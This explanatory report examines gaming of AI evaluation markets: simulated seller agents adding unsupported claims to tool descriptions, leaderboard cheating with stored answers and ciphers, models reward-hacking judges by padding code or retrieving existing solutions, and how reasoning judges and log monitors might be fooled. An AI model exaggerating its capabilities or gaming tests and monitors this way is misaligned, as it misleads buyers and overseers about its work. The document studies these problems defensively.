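The accuracy labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. They added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions with three lemons in the market and 0.8 with six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, since three of the four systems with a high label were lemons. Full information added about three correct answers per ten decisions in the market with nine lemons, yet people still made 42% of the decisions themselves even though they could have used a system that was right 90% of the time.

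Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed and gave their simulated sellers no way to leave, so their market couldn't collapse either. But they add a reason why collapse might come late. Suppose buyers of invoice modules believe that 70% are sound when only half are. They will go on paying 15 and lose 3 on the average module. This keeps honest sellers in business for a while, but at the buyers' expense, and sellers of gamed work get paid too. In a market with few lemons, buyers can make the opposite mistake, overestimating the number of bad sellers and turning down work worth buying.

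### What held the mild markets up?

The 16 mild tool markets are hard to explain with the theory of cheap talk. Sellers had the same reasons to exaggerate as in the severe markets, and buyers had no way to check a claim or punish a false one. The tools, buyers and instructions were also the same, and only the seller agents differed. Tang and colleagues conclude that only the sellers' restraint protected the buyers, and the experiment's design supports that conclusion.

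That restraint is clearest among the sellers of weak tools. With Claude Code buying, the seller-contact database ended the run with no selections under each of the other four models, yet its description still presented it as a source of seller contacts. Its sellers could see that product scrapers were winning the business, and could have copied them. But none of the four models removed the unsupported claims already in the vendors' descriptions, and all four added claims that their tools didn't deliver on.

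It is less clear whether the sellers held back out of honesty or because they didn't notice that copying would pay. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to its evidence even when told that its revenue depended entirely on selections, which fits honesty better than a lack of interest in winning. But the researchers didn't test whether it knew what a false description would earn.

The experiment's original descriptions are also evidence from a live market, since the vendors who wrote them were competing for paying customers on Apify. Buyers who relied on these descriptions succeeded on 74% to 89% of questions and never picked a weak tool, although cheap talk theory would predict inflated claims there too. Unlike the simulated sellers, the vendors have reputations and ratings to protect, and their customers can see what a tool returns. The vendors may also have written mainly for human readers and not yet learned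 what attracts an agent. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that a store could add some protection by publishing which fields each tool returns, since it already has those records.

A market that depends on sellers not exaggerating is vulnerable to any vendor that changes its model. The owner of the contact database would have gone from no selections to dozens a round by switching from Claude Opus 5 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least if every other seller had switched too. The first vendor to switch might do even better, because buyers would still have good reason to believe sellers' claims. Tang and colleagues never mixed seller models within a market, so nobody yet knows whether one seller's exaggeration would force its rivals to exaggerate too.

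## What has happened where money or rank follows a benchmark score?

Several live competitions pay or rank developers by how well their agents score on a benchmark. Much of the evidence about these competitions comes from their operators, who have good reason to describe the cheating they stopped and may have missed other cases.

### Two contests that pay the top scorer

Ridges and ORO are subnets of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Each subnet has its own task and rules for who earns tokens. In these two, developers submit agents, other participants called validators run and score them, and the developer of the highest-scoring agent collects the payment.

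Ridges pays for coding agents. According to Ridges AI's *Open Source AI Agents Competing To Help You Code* (2025), an agent's score depends on how many SWE-bench problems it solves. Staff review the top agent by hand, and if they find no malicious code, its developer receives the whole prize, worth more than $10,000 a day. Moonshot Commons' *Ridges AI (Subnet 62)*, a design proposal, adds that a record holder keeps getting paid until another agent beats the record.

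All the agents' code is public, and Ridges encourages developers to copy the leading agent and improve it. A developer whose copy solves one more problem could therefore take the whole prize, even if the change would be useless to a customer. Public code also offers some protection, because rivals have a strong incentive to read the winner's code and report stored answers. It is unclear whether the staff review would catch stored answers, since they aren't malicious code in the usual sense.

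The Ridges team has acknowledged a gap between its contest and real use. TAO Daily's *Ridges x Subnet Summer*, a trade press report on an interview with the team, describes a contest that gives agents generous time limits and judges them mostly on benchmark results. The team planned to add code style checks, the usual checks on proposed changes, and a record of computing costs. It also planned to turn recently accepted changes from real projects into new problems, because fixed public problems encourage developers to fit their agents to them. The report mentions attempts to knock the servers offline but no specific case of a developer gaming the score, which could mean that gaming was rare or that nobody caught it.

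ORO pays for shopping agents, which search online stores for products that meet a list of requirements. According to ORO's documentation, the agents compete every day on artificial tasks from a benchmark called ShoppingBench, and the winner earns tokens until another agent wins.

*How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, ORO's own account, written by Schilbe, reports that agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They matched each question to a stored product number and scored over 90%. Some gave only the word "Processing" where an honest agent would have explained its choice. At first, developers left the answers in plain text in their code. As ORO improved its checks, some disguised the product numbers with a simple cipher, and others planted words from the benchmark in their agents' prompts to influence the results. Schilbe doesn't blame the developers,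 because ORO wanted the best shopping agent but paid for the highest score.

ORO then split the contest into a qualifying round on public problems and a race on hidden problems of the same kinds. Only the race decides who gets paid. The score needed to qualify rises with the last winner's score, so a win at 55% sets the next qualifying score at 50%. A language model also reads each agent's reasoning and tool calls, and lowers the agent's score if the reasoning looks thin or fake.

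Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that qualified with good scores also did well on the hidden problems, and that ORO removed some agents with stored answers during the races. He doesn't say how many it removed or how closely the two sets of scores matched, so outsiders can't tell how well the new rules worked. Developers could also game the reasoning judge by having an agent look up a stored answer and then write a plausible comparison of products to justify it.

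According to ORO's *Evaluation Lifecycle*, ORO releases an agent's code as soon as the agent starts earning tokens, and all other code five days after submission. Rivals can then expose cheating, but they can also copy any trick that worked.

### Cheating for rank

Some developers cheat even when the leaderboard pays no prize, perhaps because a high rank helps them sell a product. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases from its ranking of agents that do command-line tasks. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and later apologised publicly. It also changed the time limits in an earlier entry, and said it hadn't known this was cheating. QuantFlow uploaded the tests for every task along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. The organisers removed both companies' agents from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.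 ForgeCode's agent repeatedly downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file, and the organisers set its score on those attempts to zero.

Terminal-Bench calls it cheating when a developer alters the benchmark or gives an agent information about particular tasks, and reward hacking when the model itself exploits a loophole. Much of what the operators describe is cheating. At ORO and OpenBlock, developers submitted agents that already contained the answers. These cases are therefore good evidence of what people do when a score brings money or rank, but little evidence of what a seller agent would do on its own.

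Under the new rules, developers must submit a full record of the agent's actions for every attempt that passes. A language model judge checks these records for reward hacking, and developers can challenge its verdict. The organisers also promised to publish the judge so that developers could check their entries before uploading them. This would help honest developers find mistakes, but it would also let dishonest ones keep adjusting an entry until the judge accepted it.

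### A search for copied fixes

In November 2025, John Yang of the SWE-bench team checked whether entries on its leaderboards had copied the official fixes. His script removed comments, ignored files the official fix had not changed, and counted a match only if every changed block of the official fix appeared word for word in the agent's patch.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Average share of exact matches | Highest share |
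|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.7% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 4% | 11.2% |
| SWE-bench, full set | 2,294 | 2.45% | 4.05% |

These figures leave out the most suspicious entry, Honeycomb, which matched 78.7% of the official fixes on Verified and 87.2% on Lite. Its match rate on Verified was far higher than the share of tasks it had solved, so Yang looked more closely. The Verified file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, and only 16 patches matched on the 500 tasks that counted towards the score. Yang concluded that the developers had probably uploaded the wrong file, with official fixes mixed in by mistake. The error probably had no effect on the Verified score.

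The low match rates rule out little besides wholesale copying of exact text. Renaming one variable would have avoided a match, so the script could miss near-copies like the one Luo and colleagues found. It would also miss answers an agent remembered but wrote differently, and patches that fool the tests without resembling the official fix. Some exact matches are probably innocent, because two programmers can easily write the same one-line repair.

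The team planned to question developers whose entries matched more than 20% of the official fixes. On Verified, an entry with an average match rate could copy another 66 fixes before reaching that limit. If it would otherwise have failed those tasks, its score would rise by about 13 percentage points.

### When the tests reject good work

A score can also mislead buyers because the tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the description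 never named, so a correct fix with any other name would fail.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. The limit could be lower, because OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hard for o3.

Some models did already know details of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the official fixes and could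 have given hints, but a second model checked the clearest cases for hints.

When tests reject correct work, even an honest seller benefits from studying them. Suppose a seller of correct invoice modules can spend 1 more to find out what the tests expect and adjust its module to pass. The buyer gains nothing from the adjustment. The table shows the seller's average profit per module at a price of 15, assuming the buyer pays nothing for a rejected module.

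| Share of sound modules the tests reject | Sound module | Sound module adjusted to the tests | Gamed module |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 in 20 | 4.25 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 in 3 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Once the tests reject more than about 7% of sound modules, the seller earns more by studying the tests. If they reject a third of sound modules, a seller that ignores the tests earns nothing, however good its work is. Gaming becomes relatively more profitable as the rejection rate rises, which undermines the buyer's attempt to be strict.

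OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because models seemed to remember fewer of its solutions. It withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them. Engineers working separately marked 249 as broken, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

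These faults can lower or raise a score. Besides overly strict tests and missing instructions, the reviewers found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, an agent that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes probably came from tests that checked too little, and others may have come from the copying that Luo and colleagues found on this benchmark, but the audit doesn't separate the two.

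OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, because customers use benchmark scores to compare the models it sells. But its findings count against its own models as well as its competitors'. They also matter for contests like Ridges. TAO Daily's *Ridges (SN62) Has Achieved Open Source SOTA (State Of The Art)* celebrates a score of 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified, part of which may reflect what the underlying models remembered.

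### Publishing only the best score

A developer can also raise its rank by entering several times and publishing only the best result, which involves no cheating inside the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their contests, leaving out ties.

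Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test several unreleased models in private and choose which score to publish. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

Private entries help even when all the models are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If luck typically moves a score by σ points, the best of *N* identical entries will on average exceed the true score by

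*c* × σ

where *c* is about 0.56 for two entries, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. To test this on the live site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. By luck alone, a company would then gain about 6 points from two entries and 22 from 27.

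Companies normally test models that differ, so they can gain more. Two versions of another Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point lead means winning only about 55% of contests, so a small advantage with voters can move a model several places. The paper also simulated larger numbers of entries, but it gives the gain as about 100 points for ten entries in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another. Because these figures conflict, the simulation supports the claim that more entries raise the best score, but not an estimate of how much.

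Choosing the best of several versions is also ordinary product development, and the winner may really be better at pleasing voters. The ranking becomes unfair when only some companies can test several versions. It becomes misleading when they publish the winner's original score, which may be partly due to luck, without testing that version again.

Companies with more private entries also see more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited, so a buyer who relied on ArenaHard would have overestimated the improvement.

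Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed that the site had treated it unfairly. They had asked the organisers about the differences in November 2024. The next month the organisers published a policy promising to show models to voters at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues say the differences continued. They urged the site to publish every score, including those of private entries, and to limit how many private models a company could test at once, for example to three.

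Coding leaderboards may have a similar problem. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 79 on Lite. They warn that a developer can try its agent with several language models and submit only the best result. They didn't measure how often this happens, which would be hard because failed trials leave no public trace. Princeton University, by contrast, submitted 21 results for one simple agent, each with a different model. For 18 of the Verified entries, the developer didn't disclose the language model, so a buyer couldn't have repeated the test.

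### What the customer gets

Martinez and Franch linked 76 of the 212 leaderboard entries to products that anyone can use, and these entries had the highest typical scores of any group. But the product may not be the same program that was tested. A company can enter a version that uses a more expensive model or makes more attempts than its customers would pay for, and still advertise the score.

The leaderboards don't check whether a fix that passes the tests is correct, but other studies do. Martinez and Franch cite an examination of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. The maintainers in METR's study rejected a much larger share, partly because they also judged style. A firm that only needs a program to run may therefore see a much lower failure rate than one that has to maintain the code for years.

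None of these studies followed a contest over time to see whether quality rose with the winning score. Ridges would be a good place to test this because it publishes its agents' code. Researchers could run each record holder on new problems and ask maintainers to judge the patches without knowing which agent wrote them. If later winners scored higher on the benchmark but the maintainers accepted no more of their work, Ridges would have been paying for higher scores without getting better software.

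## Does it help to hide or randomise the tests?

Suppose the firm's invoices come in ten equally common layouts, and a seller spends 1 for each layout its module can read. A module that reads all ten costs 10, like the sound module in the earlier example, and one that reads only two costs 2, like the gamed module. If the firm announces which two layouts it will test, the seller covers only those two and earns 15 − 2 = 13.

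The firm could instead wait for delivery and then pick two of the ten layouts at random for the test. A module that can read *m* of the ten layouts passes with probability *m*(*m* − 1)/90, because it has to read both layouts picked.

| Layouts covered | Cost | Chance of passing | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2% | −1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 22% | −1.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 80% | 3 |
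| 10 | 10 | 100% | 5 |

The firm still runs only two tests, but the seller now earns most by covering all ten layouts, because it can't tell which ones are safe to skip.

This protection depends on what the seller believes. If the firm has sample invoices in only five of the layouts and the seller works out which five, a module for those five passes every time and earns 10. The same happens if somebody leaks the samples. But a seller that wrongly believes the firm can test all ten will cover all ten. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* only measured what agents had neglected, but a buyer that bases payment on hidden tests also hopes to change what sellers do.

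### When neither side knows every task

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, turns this reasoning into a model of an evaluator and an AI developer. A task is anything that gives an AI model a score, and each task is weighted by how much it matters to society. The evaluator wants the highest weighted average over all tasks, while the developer cares only about its score on the evaluator's test. Each knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, the developer builds its AI model, and the evaluator then runs the test. In a market, a buyer or platform takes the evaluator's place and a seller the developer's.

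When the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, only those tasks affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove that for any incomplete set, some missing tasks and weights would make the developer's best choice worse for society than another model. They prove this worst case by adding a missing task on which a different model does extremely well. Publishing may do little harm if the skills needed for the published tasks carry over to the others.

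Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from its private set. The developer does best by maximising its average score over all the tasks it knows, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to appear. It therefore works even on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, as long as it thinks they might be in the set. An evaluator that knows less than the developer can thus benefit from the developer's knowledge by keeping its own list secret.

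The resulting loss to society is at most

4*B* × *D*

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. *D* measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the true weights, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A seller that expects tests on only nine of the ten layouts has a *D* of 0.1, so the bound allows a loss of 0.4*B*. Skipping one layout in ten actually costs the firm 0.1*B*. A seller that expects only five layouts has a *D* of 0.5, and the bound is then 2*B*, which says nothing because no loss can exceed *B*. The evaluator can't observe *D* in any case. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure and may not be consistent.

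Economists had earlier found a related use for secrecy. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reviews a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer randomises between two ways of weighting a worker's results on two kinds of work. The worker then spreads effort over both. Randomising can beat the best transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about where the worker's own advantages lie.

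The earlier example with efforts *t* and *u* shows why. Suppose the buyer can test either kind of work, but only one per job, and tosses a coin after delivery to choose which one to pay for, at 2 per unit. A seller that dislikes risk even slightly will split its effort equally so that it earns the same either way. It puts in five units, 2.5 of each kind. If the value of the work is *t* × *u*, the joint gain is 6.25 − 0.5 = 5.75, compared with 4 under flat pay and −0.5 when the buyer pays 1 per unit for *t* alone.

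### How quickly the secret leaks

According to the announcement of a session at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, private, continually refreshed benchmarks make it impossible by design for a model to train on the test. That is true only of questions nobody has used yet. As the review of private benchmarks points out, when an AI model runs on its maker's servers, the maker receives each question in full and can store it. A firm that runs a finished module on its own computer keeps its tests hidden from the seller, unless it sends the seller an error report that describes them.

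In the repeated version of their model, Truong and colleagues let the evaluator reveal *k* tasks in each round, after which the developer updates its beliefs. If there are |*F*| tasks in all, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|)

Since the loss can't exceed *B*, the bound is informative only while *kt* is below |*F*|/3. Revealing fewer tasks keeps the bound informative for longer but makes scores noisier, because a score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/*k*. The table assumes 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks and gives the score's standard deviation for a model that passes half of them.

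| Tasks revealed per round | Rounds for which the bound is informative | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 50 points |
| 5 | 66 | 22 points |
| 20 | 16 | 11 points |
| 50 | 6 | 7 points |

A buyer that uses five tasks a round can keep its tests secret for a long time, but can hardly distinguish a seller that passes 40% of tasks from one that passes 60%.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. The developer's choice is the best one under its own beliefs, so the loss can't exceed *B* times the total difference between those beliefs and the true weights. That total is 2*D*, so a factor of 2 is enough. The bound would then stay informative for 19 rounds with 50 tasks a round, and for 199 rounds with five.

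Its assumptions about the developer matter more. The developer must know every task and begin with the right weights. The proof also assumes that it holds this initial belief as firmly as if it had already seen |*F*| tasks. After 300 of the 1,000 tasks have come out, the developer would give those observations a weight of only 300/1,300, or 23%. The theorem as stated gives the initial belief the weight of a single observation, which is so weak that the bound would be uninformative after the first task. A seller that notices 20 test invoices in a row from the same five suppliers would probably stop working on the other layouts long before the formula suggests. Each tested delivery with feedback also counts as a round, so a seller with many customers, or several sellers that share what they see, would learn even faster.

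### Adding new tasks

An evaluator can counter leaks by changing what it tests. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator discovers one gap in its coverage each round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. This makes what the developer learned earlier outdated. Their bound on the loss falls over time, but only to a floor that depends on how well the added tasks represent the missing ones.

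The evaluator might learn of gaps from users, who encounter tasks at random and complain more often about worse failures. A firm will complain if its module crashes on Swiss invoices, but if the module enters the wrong amount and nobody notices, the firm won't complain and the gap will stay open.

To test the model, Truong and colleagues took the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and statistically reduced them to eight underlying skills. They then simulated a developer with a fixed amount of ability to divide among the skills. The evaluator knew only 90 of the 400 tasks in the pool, those that used none of four hidden skills. Publishing more of those 90 tasks didn't raise the developer's overall performance above a fixed ceiling. When the evaluator secretly drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough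 sample tasks came close to the best possible result. Developers that knew about fewer skills improved less.

Over 200 rounds without new tasks, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When ρ was 10% or 20%, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and adding few, which Truong and colleagues say many existing benchmarks do.

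The exam questions in this test are real, but the developer is a formula that behaves as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the theory's arithmetic and doesn't show how sellers respond to secrecy. Even within the simulation, one of the paper's rules was imprecise. It gave about 12 tasks to reveal each round at ρ = 10% and 10 at ρ = 1%, while costs were lowest at 34 and 3. Truong and colleagues still consider the rule usable, partly because costs at ρ = 10% hardly changed over a wide range of tasks revealed.

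Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, Stanford University's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

New hidden tasks can also reward the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with 13 benchmarks, 51 groups of customers and six AI developers whose decisions were made by language models. It measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the customers it was most relevant to. When all the benchmarks became private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three. One of the three was a clinical test meant to measure mainly knowledge. Its hidden version gave more credit to reasoning, where the developers were already strong, so scores rose although customers were no better off.

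These changes came almost entirely from the different weights in the hidden tests. When the researchers hid the tests but kept the weights the same, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. A smaller gap in this simulation mostly reflects lower scores rather than better products for customers. Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test, and it gives little evidence on whether secrecy makes developers work more broadly.

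### Restricting what each score reveals

A seller can learn about hidden tests from its scores, even if nobody sees the tests themselves. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that anyone who checks one idea after another against the same held-out data will start to fit that data. They propose a way to reuse the data safely, called a reusable holdout.

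*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit answers and see a score based on hidden correct answers. It describes an attack that requires no skill. If each question has two possible answers, the attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of those sets. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden answers would produce a score of about 61%. On new questions, the attacker would still score about 50%.

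The Ladder stops this by giving less feedback. It reports a new score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can receive only about 100 new scores, however many entries it submits. Another version replaces the fixed margin with a statistical test of whether the improvement is large enough.

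Blum and Hardt prove that the best score shown will probably be close to the true one. For *N* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the error is at most of the order of

(log *N* / *n*)^(1/3)

while the attack on an ordinary leaderboard can produce an error of the order of √(*N*/*n*). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter. When the researchers simulated the attack, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading and the Ladder stayed nearly accurate.

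Using the Ladder to rescore 1,785 entries from 200 teams in a real Kaggle contest hardly changed the rankings. This suggests the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. It doesn't show how much protection the method gives in practice, because that contest had little overfitting to begin with.

The simplest version assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds, so a seller with ten accounts would force the platform to collect ten times as much. Blum and Hardt also describe a more cautious version that doesn't need this assumption, which checks each new entry against the ranks on the leaderboard.

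The Ladder guarantees accurate scores only for the kind of work tested. If every hidden invoice uses one of five common layouts, a module that reads only those five will get a high score, and the score will correctly predict how it does on other invoices in those layouts. The firm will still have trouble with the other five. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies this kind of specialisation, in which competing developers spend resources on improvements that help only on the benchmark. A seller can do that without knowing any of the test questions. To prevent it, a buyer has to widen what it tests, or at least what sellers think it might test.

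### What secrecy costs

An honest seller that fails a hidden test may not find out why. In the earlier example of tests that wrongly reject a third of sound modules, the seller could still make a profit by adjusting its module to the tests. If the tests are hidden, it can't do this and makes no profit. Hiding the tests defeats sellers that only store answers, but a slightly higher rejection rate would also drive out honest sellers.

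Faulty tests also last longer when outsiders can't read them. OpenAI found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by examining the tests, which an outsider couldn't do with a private benchmark. The holder of a private benchmark can hire reviewers, but buyers then depend on the holder to find and admit its own mistakes.

Buyers also have to trust whoever holds the hidden tests not to share them with favoured sellers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, but neither it nor the benchmark's maker disclosed this until o3 came out. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the promise, though the case doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

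Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn in their review that the SEAL tests may resemble the data Scale's clients have bought, which would help those clients even if no one leaked a question. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a simple model in which firms put more effort into influencing a benchmark when the stakes are higher and the design is easier to influence.

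The seller also has to trust whoever holds the tests, because secret tests let a buyer reject good work to save money without showing the evidence. An honest buyer could reassure sellers by publishing a digital fingerprint of the tests before work begins. In a dispute, it can then reveal the tests and prove that it hasn't changed them.

### The case for published tests

Sellers can learn what the buyer wants from published tests. In *SpecBench*, the gap on the database task shrank once agents could see tests that combined features. If the firm in the invoice example announced that it would test all ten layouts, the seller would cover all ten without guessing. The proof against published tests applies only when the published set is incomplete. A buyer that can list and test everything it needs has little reason to hide the tests, except to stop sellers from storing the answers.

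Openness also lets outsiders repeat a test, find its errors and challenge its purpose. According to Truong and colleagues, the strongest supporters of openness argue that hiding any part of a test favours companies with privileged access, and that benchmark makers should deal with leaks by continually adding tasks. HELM comes close to full openness by publishing nearly all its questions, model answers and scoring programs, but anyone can then train on them. It also withholds some medical questions to protect patients.

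Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, but publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The face recognition test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already works roughly like this. The institute keeps the test images secret, often even after an evaluation is over, but publishes its methods and detailed reports on errors, including differences between demographic groups. The institute also has no product of its own in the test.

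The firm could do the same by publishing its list of ten layouts with one example of each, and testing on other invoices drawn at random from all ten. This would tell honest sellers what to build while still failing any seller that stored the examples. The list would also make the random draw more effective by giving sellers a reason to believe that any layout may come up. That works only if the firm has invoices in all ten layouts, because sellers will eventually notice if some never appear in the tests and stop supporting them.

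## Can stronger checks replace the test suite?

Hiding the firm's 20 tests makes them harder to game, but they can still catch only the faults that show up on 20 invoices. The table lists six other checks the firm could add, with what each could reveal about the invoice module and what it could miss.

| Check | Could reveal | Could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More example tests | Wrong amounts on the layouts in the examples | Layouts that no example covers | Working out the correct entry for each example |
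| Property-based tests, which try a general rule on many generated inputs | A total that changes when the invoice lists its items in another order | Wrong entries that obey the rule | Finding rules that demand enough |
| Mutation tests, which plant faults in a program to see whether the tests notice | That none of the 20 tests covers credit notes | Faults unlike the planted ones | Many test runs on a module that already works |
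| LLM judge | Code that recognises the 20 samples | A plausible mistake in the tax calculation | Little per judgement |
| Review of the work log | An agent copying the expected entries | Honest errors, and anything the log leaves out | Getting a complete log |
| Machine-checked proof | Any breach of the written specification | Anything the specification leaves out | Writing the specification |

### More tests and better tests

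Adding examples improves detection only slowly. If a module gets one invoice in 100 wrong, 20 randomly chosen invoices have an 18% chance of revealing the fault. With 100 invoices the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 300. A bookkeeper also has to enter each one by hand to establish the right answer.

Property-based tests avoid most of that work. The firm could generate 10,000 invoices and require that the entered net amount plus tax always equal the entered total, or that writing 1,000 as 1'000 never change the entry. The second rule would catch a module that can't read Swiss invoices. But a module that enters zero for everything passes both tests, so the firm also needs a rule that the entry match the invoice. It can check this on generated invoices because it knows their amounts, though real invoices may be messier.

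Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch faults, not whether the seller's work is good. The firm takes a working module, changes a plus to a minus or deletes the code for credit notes, and reruns the 20 tests. If all 20 still pass, the tests don't cover that part of the job. The planted faults are usually small mistakes, so a module that only looks up stored answers could still pass tests that catch all of them.

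### Judges, users and work logs

Training can expose a check's weaknesses, because a model learns whatever scores well. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how well four checks worked when Alibaba's Qwen team used them to train coding agents: test suites for software repairs, LLM judges for web pages, users' reactions for everyday programming, and an evaluator agent for whole projects. Each check was used on a different kind of task, so the results can't be used to rank them.

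The judge for web pages scored screenshots and code against a checklist of about 26 items. It ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judging model. It agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, though ties may explain some of the disagreement. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more to a buyer, who has to choose between particular pieces of work.

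Models trained against judges of this kind learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that used each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Models trained with this judge got better test scores without the extra length.

The evaluator agent turned a project's specification into a checklist, inspected the finished program and gave it a score. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a program that didn't work as a whole. Some repaired the code before judging it. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67% of the time, up from 58%, but adding more rules lowered the rate to 60%.

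When Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest evaluator model, graded the programs, those that scored high enough to count as acceptable averaged only 62% on the projects' original tests. Some of those tests may reject valid alternative solutions, but a firm that paid based on the evaluator's score would probably buy many incomplete programs.

Users know best what they wanted, but they seldom state it explicitly. In the team's records of developers working with a coding assistant, 20% of replies after the opening request were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. These reactions were useful for training, but a buyer agent that pays on delivery has to decide whether to pay before it gets any.

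For software repairs, the Qwen team added a monitor that checked the log of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran and the web pages it opened. The logs showed shortcuts that helped agents pass the tests. In one analysis, attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The team then penalised suspicious attempts during training. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests with a suspicious log was 28.6% without the penalties and 0.6% with them. The share that passed with a clean log rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to set the penalties and measure the result, so the 28.6% and 0.6% figures leave out any shortcuts the monitor can't detect. The team kept adding patterns to the monitor because the model could find new shortcuts as it improved.

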